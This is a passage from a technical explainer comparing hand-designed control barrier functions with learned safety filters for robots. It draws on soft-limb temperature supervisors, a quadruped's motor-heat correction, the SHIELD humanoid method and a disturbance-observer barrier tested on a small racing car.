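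Hand-designed rules can be wrong even when they are easy to check, as with the coil supervisor's formula, where the real coils exceeded their limit at high values of γ. Separate rules can also conflict. Suppose the cart's brakes have their own temperature cap. At high speed with hot brakes, the position barrier may require full braking while the temperature cap forbids it, so no action satisfies both rules even though each can be satisfied alone.

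A learned filter can have an advantage here. Suppose the margin is the smaller of the distance to the limit and the gap between the brakes' temperature and their maximum, and the critic receives the brake temperature. Q-learning can then find the states from which the cart can't avoid breaking one of the two limits, and the filter would slow the cart earlier when its brakes are hot. An engineer could derive the same rule, but would first have to notice that the limits conflict. A humanoid with dozens of joints may have far too many such combinations of limits to work through by hand.

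However, a filter trained in a simulator still needs a model, often a more complete one than a hand-designed limit does. The temperature supervisor needs three coefficients for each coil, whereas Sue and colleagues had to simulate the whole limb's movement, with an error of about 15°. A written rule also applies wherever its assumptions hold, as with the limb against the wall, while a critic's estimates may not be useful for states missing from its training.

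Neither kind of filter is always more cautious. The hand-designed barrier for the pendulum ruled out about two-thirds of the safe speed range at the upright position, and the learned filter for the soft limb needed a threshold so high that it probably ruled out much of the limb's range. A hand-designed barrier offers a stronger guarantee if its model is right, but both kinds lose their guarantees when the robot behaves differently from the model.

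### A learned filter inside fixed limits

A robot can also use both approaches together. On a soft limb, the learned filter could choose which coil to heat, and a temperature supervisor could then cap the current. The supervisor should come last so that an error in the network cannot override it. The supervisor would use a formula because temperature is easy to model, and the learned filter would handle the bend, which is harder to model.

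Fixed limits can also protect a robot while it gathers training data. *Self-Sensing for Proprioception and Contact Detection in Soft Robots* (2024) used the same kind of temperature supervisor while a soft limb made random movements. Researchers often need such movements to learn a model, but without a temperature limit, the movements could overheat the coils.

The learned filter should train with the fixed limits in place. If a temperature cap halves the cart's braking but was absent during training, the critic will rate as safe some states from which the cart cannot stop in time, just as it would on a wet floor. The critic also needs an input that shows when the cap is about to act, in this case the measured brake temperature.

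Wan and colleagues used a similar combination on their four-legged robot. They kept the walking policy fixed and trained a second network to correct its joint commands based on the temperatures of the 12 motors. The training simulator modeled heat flow between the motors, the onboard computer and the air. The reward penalized rising temperatures much more heavily as a motor approached 60 °C, so the network learned to change the commands very little while the motors were cool.

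With this correction, the real robot completed the 650 m route in about 13 minutes, and its motors stayed below 50 °C. The motors still needed their built-in protection, because the correction did not eliminate overheating. In simulated climbs that started at 58 °C, it reduced the share of runs with overheating from about 70% to less than 10%. In about 70% of these runs on stairs, the robot also left its planned path, because it had learned to turn away when climbing heated the motors too quickly. Leaving the path may be acceptable in an open field, but not beside a drop.

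### A learned correction to a written barrier

Engineers can also keep a readable barrier and learn only the errors in its model. *SHIELD* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) did this for a Unitree G1 humanoid walking around obstacles and people. In the written model, the robot moves at exactly the commanded velocity. For each of two walking controllers, the team recorded about six minutes of walking on the real robot and trained a network to predict the range of likely differences between the commanded and actual motion.

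At run time, the method works as follows:

1. The network predicts the next error from the last four states and commands.
2. The filter subtracts the average predicted error from the velocity command. If the robot tends to walk 0.1 m/s too fast, the filter asks for 0.1 m/s less.
3. It then searches for the closest command that keeps the expected value of h at the next step at or above βh(now).

The barrier function h increases with the distance to the nearest obstacle, and β is the share of h, between 0 and 1, that the robot must keep. The filter also subtracts a term that grows with the uncertainty of the prediction, so it leaves more room when the robot's motion is less predictable. The filter regularly recalculates β from a permitted risk of failure over the next few steps, rather than using a fixed gain.

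On the real humanoid, the plain barrier either let the robot hit an obstacle or made it so cautious that it took almost twice as long to reach its goal. With the learned correction, the robot passed the obstacles without contact. It also avoided people outdoors while an operator steered it with a joystick. Yang and colleagues don't give the number of trials, so these results don't establish a collision rate.

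The risk guarantee is also weak over long runs. In the team's simulation, it covered only 0.1 seconds at a time (ten steps of 0.01 seconds), and the risks of successive periods add up. A 20-second run contains 200 such periods. If each has a permitted risk of 1%, the bound for the whole run is 200%, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 100%. Guaranteeing a risk of at most 1% for the run would require a limit of 0.005% per period. The proof covers only one obstacle and assumes that the network predicts the errors correctly.

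Kalaria, Lin and Dolan (2024), in *Disturbance Observer-based Control Barrier Functions with Residual Model Learning*, added two corrections to the condition of a hand-written barrier. A neural network learns lasting errors in the model, such as those caused by skidding tyres, while a disturbance observer handles sudden ones. The observer compares the predicted motion with the measured motion and treats the remaining difference as a disturbance, such as wind.

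They tested this on a small physical racing car that learned to drive back and forth around a forbidden circle, for ten minutes per method. Without a barrier, the car violated the constraints for an average of 146.1 time steps per trip. With a barrier, the average was 7.33 steps using only the learned correction, 2.60 using only the observer and 2.07 using both. Trip time also fell, from 5.42 seconds without a barrier to 3.37 seconds with both corrections. The team gives no hardware average for the hand-written barrier without corrections, so most of the improvement may come from the barrier itself. The difference between 2.60 and 2.07 could be due to chance.

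Both methods improve the prediction of the next state but leave the engineer to choose h. Even a perfect prediction cannot make up for an unsuitable h, such as the cart's plain distance to the limit. A learned correction helps only if the engineer's barrier already excludes irrecoverable states, whereas a safety Q-function learns which states are irrecoverable.
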